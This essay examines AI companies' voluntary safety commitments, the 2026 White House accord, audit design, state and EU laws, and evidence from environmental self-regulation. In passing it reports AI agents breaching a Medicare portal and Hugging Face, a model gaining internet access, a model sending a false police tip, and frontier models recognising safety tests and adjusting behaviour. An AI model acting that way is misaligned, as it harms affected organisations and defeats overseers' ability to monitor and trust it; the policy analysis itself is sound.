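A company can also give up some of a model's abilities. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

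Moonshot gave up 9.5 of the 57.5 points it could have gained, about a sixth. The new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. But Moonshot planned to publish the weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot withdraw it or make them keep its safeguards, so removing dangerous knowledge during training is one of the few protections that might last.

Moonshot had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so those commitments cannot explain its decision. It may have wanted to avoid trouble with governments, or its leaders may have worried about misuse. The sacrifice doesn't seem to have hurt the model's general performance much, since the model ranked first among open-weight models on one independent index in early December.

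### The computing power OpenAI promised in 2023

OpenAI did much worse on an earlier promise. In July 2023, it announced a team to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, spread over four years. In May 2024, the team's two leaders left and OpenAI disbanded it. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, one of the departing leaders, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

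OpenAI could argue that it had three years left and that other teams also worked on alignment. Outsiders cannot settle this because OpenAI did not publish how much computing power it had in July 2023 or how much it used for this research.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total.

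Anthropic's ASL-3 promise was easier for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic had to decide about the safeguards before releasing a model, and users and independent testers could then try to get past the classifiers. OpenAI's research team had no launch to delay and no public accounts to cite, so managers could refuse its requests one at a time, with no obvious moment when the company broke its promise.

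### How quickly did companies disclose their failures?

The 2026 incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, tested how openly companies report problems. The table shows when each incident happened and when the company disclosed it. The Australian case comes from Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the count of 19 cases from Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), and the police case from another Fortune report in October 2026.

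| Event | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI concluded that Astra might have Critical hacking ability | 6 August | To the public on 7 August |
| An OpenAI research model gained internet access | 20 September | To the public by the end of September |
| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | To the Australian government in September |
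| OpenAI agents misbehaved in 19 published cases | Mostly May or June | To the public by 16 October |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website | July | About two months later |

OpenAI disclosed its concerns about Astra within a day, although no law or outside complaint seems to have forced it to. Disclosure was much slower when agents had affected other organisations, which is when a warning matters most. A hospital or government agency can't check its systems for damage if it doesn't know anything happened.

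A company may report a problem late because it failed to notice it or because it noticed and said nothing. These failures need different remedies. Better monitoring would have helped if OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach only in September, while a reporting deadline would have helped if it had known since June.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in also came in stages. Staff described it at a security conference on 5 August, but Forlini noted that two weeks later the public still did not know what OpenAI had asked the agents to do. METR published a brief independent investigation that month. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in despite its disclosures.

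Both companies changed their practices. OpenAI had monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its more capable models used tools. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

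These changes are more concrete than most of the commitments in the companies' frameworks, but the evidence for them comes mainly from the companies. Comparing developers by their number of published incidents is also unfair, because a company that monitors its agents closely and reports what it finds will appear to have more failures than one that does not monitor them.

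## What do outside auditors and laws add to a voluntary promise?

Outsiders know about most of the changes AI companies made in 2026 only because the companies announced them. An outside auditor could check these claims, and a law could penalise a company for breaking a promise. The White House turned to auditors in 2026, while California, New York, Illinois and the European Union turned to law.

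### What the six companies signed

The accord of 29 September 2026 is two pages long, including a page of signatures. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The White House also calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence, but Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

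Later lists name SpaceX instead of xAI. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, bought xAI, his AI company, in February 2026, so both names refer to the same developer. Some reports, including Martinez's *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling* (2026), call it SpaceXAI. No list includes Amazon or Microsoft, although both signed the 2023 commitments and belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

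Under the accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
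- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. But the accord created no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

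The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan lists what each company then agreed to do:

| Date | What the company should have done by then |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| 31 December 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a dated roadmap for building its technical controls |
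| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Tried to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether it is keeping the accord |

Outsiders will be able to check some of these promises easily, such as whether each company has announced a roadmap by early January. The promise about the board is weaker because a company only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

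The order of the deadlines could cause problems. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December but doesn't need minimum standards until a month later, so it may agree on the terms of the audit before anyone has written down what the controls should achieve. If the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee could meet on the day the standards take effect, when it would have little to review except plans.

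The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until around 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that the task force had commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers. One of the study's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. That warning creates a regulatory threat, but a weak one while the president opposes new legislation.

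Supporters of the accord have reservations too. Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Londono writes at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, told reporters that the accord was "a start". Critics such as Alex Pascal, who wants legal liability and regulation, object to relying on promises at all. Some auditors welcome the accord but want rules for their own profession.

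### What makes an audit informative?

Outsiders can learn a great deal or almost nothing from an audit, depending on what the auditor can see, what standard the company must meet, who chooses the auditor, who reads the report and what happens if the company fails the audit.

Auditors need access to more than a small sample of tasks, because dangerous behaviour may be too rare to appear in the sample. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million tasks a month and try to break out of their test environment in one of every 100,000, or 100 times a month. An auditor who looks at 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing any of these attempts. The auditor would learn more from the company's own alerts and from interviews with the staff who handle them. Auditors also need a way to find attempts that the alerts missed, for example by planting a simulated break-out and seeing whether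 anyone notices.

The companies agreed to make sure their models do not access systems in unexpected ways. But an auditor who finds five such cases in a year cannot say whether the company passed, because there are no criteria for how many cases, or how serious, count as a failure. If each company writes its own minimum standards, one could promise to investigate alerts within an hour and another within a month, and both could receive a clean report. Certification of chemical plants under Responsible Care had the same weakness.

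Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a developer that hires a firm to assess controls the same firm helped design. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and writes a favourable report, which customers may mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. These gaps are real, although Desai's company sells this kind of audit and would benefit from stricter rules.

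An auditor who never worked on the controls can still have a conflict of interest, because the company that pays for the audit can hire someone else next year. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor says the accord should include rules for the profession, partly to protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. If a thorough $2 million audit and a superficial $200,000 one both satisfy the accord, the careful firm will struggle to find clients.

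The best evidence on this problem comes from a field experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

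The researchers chose the plants at random, so selection effects cannot explain the result. But the audits in Gujarat were part of a legal regime with a fixed pollution limit, so an honest report could lead to punishment. Independent auditors may achieve less under the accord, which has no common limit and no penalty.

Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Directors can act on an honest private report, so it may still help, but customers, legislators and competitors learn nothing from it unless the company publishes it. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, a private audit makes directors more likely to notice a breach but does not raise p, the chance that outsiders notice one. Full publication could reveal security weaknesses to attackers, so a sensible compromise would be to publish the scope, the method, the main findings and what the auditor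 did not examine. Desai recommends that reports state most of these clearly.

**Consequences.** The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds. Its power depends on who controls the board. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors. The accord also doesn't require a company that fails an audit to delay a release. Nuclear inspectors have more influence because they share their findings with the industry's insurer, which affects what each company pays for insurance.

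The table compares these needs with what the companies have agreed to.

| What an informative audit needs | What the accord and its deadlines settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The auditor assesses whether the controls work | Which records, models and staff the auditor can see |
| Criteria | Each company will have minimum internal standards by 31 January | Whether the standards are strict or the same for every company |
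| Independence | The auditor must be external and independent | What independence means, who is qualified and who chooses |
| Publication | The board committee receives the report | Whether anyone outside the company can read it |
| Consequences | The committee makes sure that the company fixes problems | What happens if the company does not |

The accord does not fully settle any of the five, which is unsurprising for a one-page text. The companies can fill the gaps as they write standards together, and their first contracts with auditors will show how seriously they take that task.

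Accountants have begun to develop methods that the companies could use. Desai describes a joint service from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines an established type of security controls examination with quarterly technical tests of a company's agents. Frequent testing matters because a developer that releases a new model every three months would replace the audited model three or four times by the next annual audit.

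Auditing also requires two kinds of expertise. Someone who is good at making a model misbehave may not know how to check whether a company's managers follow their own procedures, and an accountant who can check this may not recognise a dangerous result. Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

### Who would write the standards?

An industry body could give every company's auditor the same criteria. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a body in a July 2026 essay. By mid-September, leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

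Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. FINRA is an example of co-regulation and has much more power than a typical trade association. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

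An AI body that copied only FINRA's private ownership would lack most of this power. If it told a developer that a new model was unsafe to release, the developer could leave the body and release the model anyway, whereas a stockbroker in a similar position has to comply or stop trading. The developer might lose some customers, but as the earlier halting example showed, the profits from staying ahead of competitors can outweigh a large loss of reputation. Copying FINRA fully would require a law that made membership compulsory.

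Musk suggested a different arrangement, in which developers, including three or four leading Chinese companies, test each other's models before release. Rivals have the expertise to find faults and a motive to look hard. But they might use the tests to learn how a competitor's model works or to delay its launch. They might also go easy on each other, since each company that criticises a rival will soon need that rival's approval.

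Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" so that they can check whether staff follow safety practices. That would be more access than the accord provides. OpenAI backed a similar idea in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process. An evaluator who is present all year could see how managers respond when a test goes badly, which a visiting auditor may never learn. But evaluators who work beside a team every day may come to share its outlook.

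Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes standards for measurement, ways to tell affected outsiders about failed tests, a duty to fix faults and a clear division of responsibilities. Companies could create the standards themselves, but a duty to fix faults is harder to create without government, because a company that agrees to it can also withdraw.

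Rubio-Licht similarly concludes that evaluators need leverage, such as a rule that a company must fix a failing model or withhold it. Leverage matters most when the company would rather not act. Voluntary tests can still be useful without it, because a company that sincerely wants to avoid an accident will act on a bad result, and a company may stop work when a model threatens the company's own systems, as OpenAI did in 2026.

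### When does breaking a promise break the law?

A voluntary promise can have legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. Under its policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and to affect their choices. State attorneys general enforce similar laws.

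Facebook's case shows how the law can make a voluntary privacy promise enforceable. In 2011, the FTC accused the company of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted a binding order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

AI safety promises are harder to enforce in this way. Many are too vague for anyone to prove that a company broke them. A company can usually withdraw a promise openly before breaking it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. The promise must also matter to customers, and a customer who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how well the developer tested its knowledge of viruses. An agency must also be willing to bring the case. Duball noted that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

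Investors may have a stronger claim than customers. Companies that sell shares to the public must not mislead investors about important facts. In the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of the harm that autonomous systems could cause. If a company falsely told investors that it tested every model thoroughly, and an accident then reduced the company's value, shareholders could sue. This protects the public only indirectly, and only against accidents that lower the share price.

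Legislators can avoid many of these difficulties by requiring companies to keep their promises. California did so in SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about how well they comply. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation without having to show that any customer relied on the promise.

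Like California's law, the Seoul commitments called for published frameworks, but a company that ignored its framework risked only its reputation. In California it now risks a lawsuit, and the law also protects employees who report certain dangers. Employees are often the only people who know that a team skipped a test, so protecting them may expose more breaches than the threat of a fine prevents.

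But SB 53 largely lets the company decide what its framework promises. A developer can revise the document as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law may therefore encourage vaguer promises, which are harder to break. Anthropic published a separate document for the California law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Two months later, it withdrew its broad promise to pause, changing only the voluntary policy.

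The law's reporting rules also have gaps. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a medical data portal without hurting anyone might fall outside the rule, even though the portal's owner would urgently want to know.

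Other governments have added to this approach.

| Law | When it applies | What it adds to a voluntary promise |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | A duty to publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | A yearly independent audit of large frontier developers |
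| The EU's AI Act | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models | Duties to assess and reduce severe risks, with large fines |

New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have allowed up to $10 million, but the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law.

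Illinois is the first state to require audits. They will be yearly and start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The companies that signed the White House accord should have auditors at least a year before then. If those auditors develop good methods, Illinois could use those methods. But if the first audits are superficial, companies may argue that this is normal practice.

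The European Union combines law and voluntary action more closely. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A code of practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and others, explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

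Signing therefore has a practical benefit, which may explain why Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter goes further than the accord in several ways. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks when they release it. They must also generally have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already known to be safe or they cannot find suitable evaluators after a genuine search. They must report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days.

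Penalties vary greatly. The company in the earlier halting example would have to expect another $480 million in losses before it had a financial reason to keep its promise, so a $1 million fine under California's law would hardly affect its decision. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $300 million, which is still too little. With revenue of $16 billion, the maximum would be $480 million, which would be enough only if the company was certain to receive it.

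A law with small fines can still help when a promise costs little to keep. In the earlier testing example, the company saved $2 million by skipping a test. A $1 million fine would not by itself outweigh that saving, even if the state was sure to find out. But a duty to publish test results would make skipping the test more visible, and the $20 million loss of reputation would then be the main deterrent. For many safety promises, the information a law produces may be more useful than the fines it allows.

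### California's case against OpenAI

Courts can also hold a company responsible for harm even if it broke no specific promise. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

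Foreseeability may matter because it is hard to blame a company for an accident nobody could have expected. According to Duball, The New York Times had already reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. If a court accepts this account, it could help the state show that OpenAI had been warned. A safety framework could have a similar effect, because a company that publishes a list of dangers has trouble arguing later that it did not foresee them.

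This could discourage companies from writing detailed frameworks. But a company that can show it identified a danger and followed its own safeguards has better evidence that it was careful. Which effect is stronger depends on how courts treat companies that made an honest effort and still had an accident.

OpenAI also faces a class action over the same incident. The law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the case jointly with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which brings cases about technological risks. They claim that the break-in violated a California law against unauthorised access to computers, and that OpenAI cannot defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own. If courts accepted that defence, developers would have less reason to control their agents closely.

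Lawsuits give outsiders access that no voluntary audit guarantees, because a court can order a company to hand over emails and require executives to answer questions under oath. But lawsuits are slow, usually begin after the harm, and work poorly for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company. The lawsuits against AI developers are too new to show how much liability will change developers' conduct, but they have already shown other companies that publishing an account of a failure does not prevent a lawsuit over it.

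### Do voluntary promises delay laws?

A voluntary promise may help bring about a law by showing legislators what is practical, or it may delay one by persuading people that they don't need it. The best direct evidence of delay comes from environmental policy. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments with three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. The experiments tested how learning about companies' voluntary programmes changed each group's demand for government regulation.

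Relatively modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek stricter rules, even though activists and officials know more about the subject and might have been harder to reassure. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

This kind of experiment avoids the selection effect that weakens many studies of voluntary programmes. But it measures what people want shortly after they learn about a programme, not whether a legislature passes a law years later, which also depends on lobbying, elections and accidents. People reassured by a company's promise may also become angrier than before if the company breaks it.

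If the result applies to AI, the White House accord should reassure people less than a promise from the whole industry would, because Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer have not joined. Persuading them to join would make the accord more effective at improving safety and at discouraging legislation.

Delaying a law does not always make people worse off. Suppose a law would halve the risk of a catastrophe and has a 30% chance of passing if companies promise nothing. On average, the law reduces the risk by 15%. Now suppose the companies make a promise that reduces the risk by a smaller amount until a law replaces it, but also makes the law less likely to pass. The table shows how far the law's chances can fall before the promise does more harm than good. The figures are invented.

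| The promise reduces risk by | It does net harm if the law's chance of passing falls from 30% to below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 22.2% |
| 2% | 27.1% |

A promise that cuts the risk by 10% is worth having unless it more than halves the chance that the law passes. But a promise that cuts the risk by only 2% does more harm than good if it lowers that chance by even three percentage points. The most worrying promises are therefore those that sound impressive but achieve little, because they can reassure people as much as a strict promise would.

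Standalone voluntary programmes, which the legal scholar Inaraja Vera defends, have their most favourable setting where legislation has almost no chance, because there is little for them to delay. Trump opposed federal AI legislation before the companies signed the accord, and Congress was already at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier set of proposals from a House task force and that consensus was "elusive". Duball calls the accord a stopgap for federal legislation. The accord probably did little to reduce the chance of a federal law in 2026, although it might do more harm under a president or Congress more willing to legislate.

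State laws suggest that voluntary action can also make legislation easier to write and pass. Companies had been publishing safety frameworks for two years when California made them compulsory, so legislators could copy an existing practice. Companies with frameworks also had less reason to oppose the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. Following a safety policy while a competitor ignores it puts a company at a disadvantage, so a careful company may prefer a rule that applies to both.

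California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors every year. The law the state later passed stayed closer to what companies were already doing. Voluntary frameworks may have made it easier to pass some law, but they may also have made a weaker law look sufficient. We can't tell from one state whether a stricter law would have passed if companies had published nothing.

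The federal government could still override the states' AI laws. Members of Congress have tried before, and a promise such as the accord lets them argue that companies are already under control. If Congress succeeded without replacing the laws' requirements, publishing frameworks, reporting incidents and paying for audits would become voluntary again for companies in the United States.

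## Which conditions separate success from failure?

Voluntary schemes differ in many ways at once, so a single case cannot show why one succeeded or failed. Several researchers have therefore compared large numbers of schemes, almost all outside AI, to find what the successful ones have in common.

### What comparisons of many schemes found

The largest comparison of schemes is *Using regulation as a last resort?*, published in 2015 by the RSPB, a British nature conservation charity. The charity's researchers searched the web and found enough information to assess 161 schemes, more than half of them from the European Union. They scored each scheme 0, 0.5 or 1 on up to three measures: how many of its targets it met, how ambitious those targets were, and what share of the relevant companies took part.

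Of the 161 schemes, 82% scored zero on at least one measure. Among schemes with enough information on a given measure, 64% scored zero for meeting targets, 78% for ambition and 57% for participation.

The charity multiplied these scores to estimate a scheme's impact, so a single zero made the result zero, which can be too harsh. In the charity's example, half the companies in an industry join a scheme to cut emissions by 20%, and four fifths of them succeed, so the industry's emissions fall by 8%. But the scheme would score zero for participation, and therefore for impact, because a scheme earned credit for participation only if more than half the companies joined.

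The researchers also had information on all three measures for only 16% of the schemes, and some of it came from the industries themselves. In most cases they could not estimate what would have happened without the scheme. The RSPB was also not neutral, because it favours strong environmental regulation.

Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides combined nine earlier studies of American programmes, which covered more than 30,000 companies. They defined success as a measured change in pollution or a related outcome, such as recycling. Companies outside the programmes did 7.7% better than participants and 24% better than participants that monitored themselves, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008). The RSPB reports only that participants did not improve significantly compared with other companies. Any selection effects in the nine studies would also affect the combined figures, and a percentage that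 mixes recycling with pollution is hard to interpret.

McEntaggart and colleagues reviewed about 100 sources and 21 British schemes for evidence of which design features improve participation or compliance. They did not score the schemes, but they found that the most successful British ones combined several features, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. Much of their evidence comes from companies' own explanations of why they joined, which may not match their real reasons. They also left out studies that tested whether a scheme worked but did not consider its design, so their review cannot show how often schemes succeed.

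Van der Heijden (2013), in *Voluntary environmental governance arrangements*, doubts that existing research can show which conditions make voluntary schemes succeed. Some researchers call a scheme successful if it goes beyond the law, and others if it attracts enough members, if members obey its rules, or if they outperform non-members. Most studies also cover only one scheme, industry or country, and examine a scheme's rules separately from its surroundings. If audits work only where a regulator is watching, for example, studies that look only at audits will seem to contradict one another. The review lists studies for and against each claim but does not estimate the size of any effect.

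Later work partly answers this criticism. Flankova, Tashman and colleagues (2024), in *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?*, combined 103 studies of 23 programmes and found that programmes with more rigorous internal governance did more to improve their members' environmental and financial performance. A dissertation, *Voluntary Regulation of the Environment*, also found that differences in design can explain why studies disagree. But the 2024 finding is about the overall quality of a programme's governance, so it does not show whether audits, penalties or something else made the difference.

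### What companies gain by complying

Companies are more likely to keep a promise that makes or saves them money. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions, but let them decide whether to carry out the plans. McEntaggart and colleagues cite a survey from three years later in which 81% of companies expected to carry out at least a few of their projects and 67% reported savings. They also describe a European comparison in which the paper industry did better at voluntary recycling than makers of PVC, a plastic. Its researchers attributed the difference to the more profitable market for recycled paper.

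However, 86% of the Massachusetts companies said they would keep planning reductions even if the law no longer required it. When an action pays for itself, a promise to take it may be easy to keep but change very little, because companies might have taken the action anyway.

A reward for joining is also different from a reward for improving. Germany offered lighter regulation to companies that joined a European environmental management scheme. By 2000, 6.5% of potential participants in Germany had joined, compared with 0.25% in Britain. Within Germany, Bavaria offered more relief than North Rhine-Westphalia and had higher participation (8% compared with 5%). These differences are good evidence that rewards attract members, but not that the members polluted less.

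Companies in Responsible Care apparently reduced accidents, which were costly to them, but not pollution. Because the same companies had both results, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of commercial benefit. However, accidents also threatened other companies, and pressure from those companies could explain the same result.

### Precise promises and outside checks

Almost everyone who gives advice on voluntary schemes recommends clear rules, but few researchers have tested whether they help. Van der Heijden lists five claims about rules, including that they should be clear, achievable and strict, and cites no evidence for any of them. Darnall told EPOnline that weak goals might explain some of the poor results, since specific and challenging goals lead to better performance.

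A goal can be specific without being challenging. The RSPB describes pledges by large food companies to limit their marketing to children. Monitoring commissioned by the companies' alliance found compliance above 90%, yet children's exposure to marketing for unhealthy products fell only slightly. The pledges typically covered only programmes where children under 12 made up at least 35% to 50% of the audience, so a family show with a million young viewers could be exempt if enough adults also watched. The American 33/50 programme also had a precise target and probably achieved little.

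The effects of precision and outside checking are difficult to separate, because an auditor cannot check a vague promise, and without checks a company can quietly break even a precise one.

More evidence supports outside checking. Van der Heijden cites five studies to support the claim that participants ignore rules that aren't enforced, and three to support the claim that outside monitoring improves compliance. The 24% gap that Darnall and Sides found for self-monitored companies also suggests that outside monitoring helps. But they compared whole programmes, and those with outside monitoring may have been stricter in other ways.

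Third-party certification, however, had no detectable effect on pollution or accidents under Responsible Care. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* identified 37 studies of schemes that certify goods and services as sustainable. Only 14 used methods likely to give credible results, and six of those found benefits.

The choice of auditor may explain some of this. McEntaggart and colleagues cite research showing that auditors are more lenient when the companies they inspect pay them directly, when they face more competition, and when they have worked with a company for a long time. The Gujarat experiment is the strongest evidence that independence helps, but the researchers changed several things about the audits at once, so their main result cannot show how much each change contributed.

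An honest auditor with full access could still be misled by an AI model that behaves better during tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research in which frontier models recognised safety evaluations with close to 80% accuracy and adjusted their behaviour.

### Penalties and the threat of regulation

Researchers disagree about penalties even when they cite the same study. McEntaggart and colleagues cite King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care as evidence that self-regulation fails without sanctions, while Van der Heijden lists it as evidence against the claim that sanctions improve compliance. The study cannot settle the question because Responsible Care had never expelled a member for falling short, so King and Lenox could not compare it with a version that had sanctions.

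An unused penalty is also hard to interpret, because companies may be obeying the rules for fear of it or ignoring them because they don't expect it. The Independent Press Standards Organisation, which regulates many British newspapers, can fine members up to £1 million but had never done so by 2019. McEntaggart and colleagues treat this as a weakness. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had never suspended a member by 2022, yet nuclear companies took its findings seriously.

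Excluding a company from a self-regulatory body matters only if the company needs to be a member. A nuclear company that INPO suspended would struggle to get insurance. Newspapers, by contrast, can choose not to join a strict regulator. One regulator, IMPRESS, met the requirements of a public inquiry into the press but attracted only some small and regional papers.

In Denmark's energy agreements, companies received a tax rebate for complying and lost it if they didn't, so the effect of penalties can't be separated from the effect of commercial benefit.

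The RSPB provides the broadest statistical evidence on regulatory threats. Of the schemes that operated under a credible threat of regulation, or alongside regulation or financial incentives, 34% avoided a low score on every measure assessed, compared with 8% of all other schemes. But the charity had information about these pressures for only 39% of schemes, and it grouped schemes without such pressure with those for which it had no information. Schemes under a threat had almost the same average score (0.40) as schemes with actual regulation or financial incentives (0.41). The figures suggest that government pressure helps, but not that a threat works better or worse than a law.

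Other evidence on threats is mixed. McEntaggart and colleagues cite an experiment in which the threat of punishment alone improved self-regulation. An experiment can isolate the effect of a threat, but its participants have much less to lose than a company does. A study of American factories found that those under heavy surveillance were better at carrying out their self-regulatory commitments, but explicit threats did not improve results.

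The British government also explicitly threatened large pub companies, which people had accused of taking advantage of their tenants, and set a deadline for them to improve their own rules. The companies missed the deadline and again made no progress when given another chance. The government finally introduced binding rules in 2016.

The companies may not have found the threat credible, but researchers would have to judge its credibility before seeing how companies respond, for example by checking whether a bill already had enough votes to pass. If a threat counts as credible only when companies respond to it, no evidence could count against credibility as a condition for success.

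Researchers also know more about why companies join schemes than about what the schemes achieve, as Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work?* points out. A threat might persuade a company to sign a promise but not to keep it.

### Coverage and shared exposure

Wide coverage matters partly because a scheme's total effect depends on how many companies join. In the RSPB's example, if every company joined and four fifths still complied, the industry's emissions would fall by 16% instead of 8%.

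The charity also found that schemes with more participants tended to meet more of their targets, although the correlation was weak (0.24, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Companies may try harder when fewer competitors are free riding. But the pattern could also arise because easy targets attract more companies.

A scheme doesn't need wide coverage if its purpose is to help customers find good companies. A British association for vehicle repairers accepts only about a third of applicants, and McEntaggart and colleagues consider its high standards a key factor in its apparent success. Coverage matters much more when a single company outside the scheme could cause a disaster.

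Companies share exposure when one company's failure hurts the others. In 1998, concern about salmonella led British people to eat fewer eggs. The industry responded with the British Lion mark, which requires producers to vaccinate their hens and undergo independent audits. The scheme covered about 85% of British eggs and greatly reduced salmonella. In 2017, the food safety regulator said even vulnerable people could eat Lion eggs raw.

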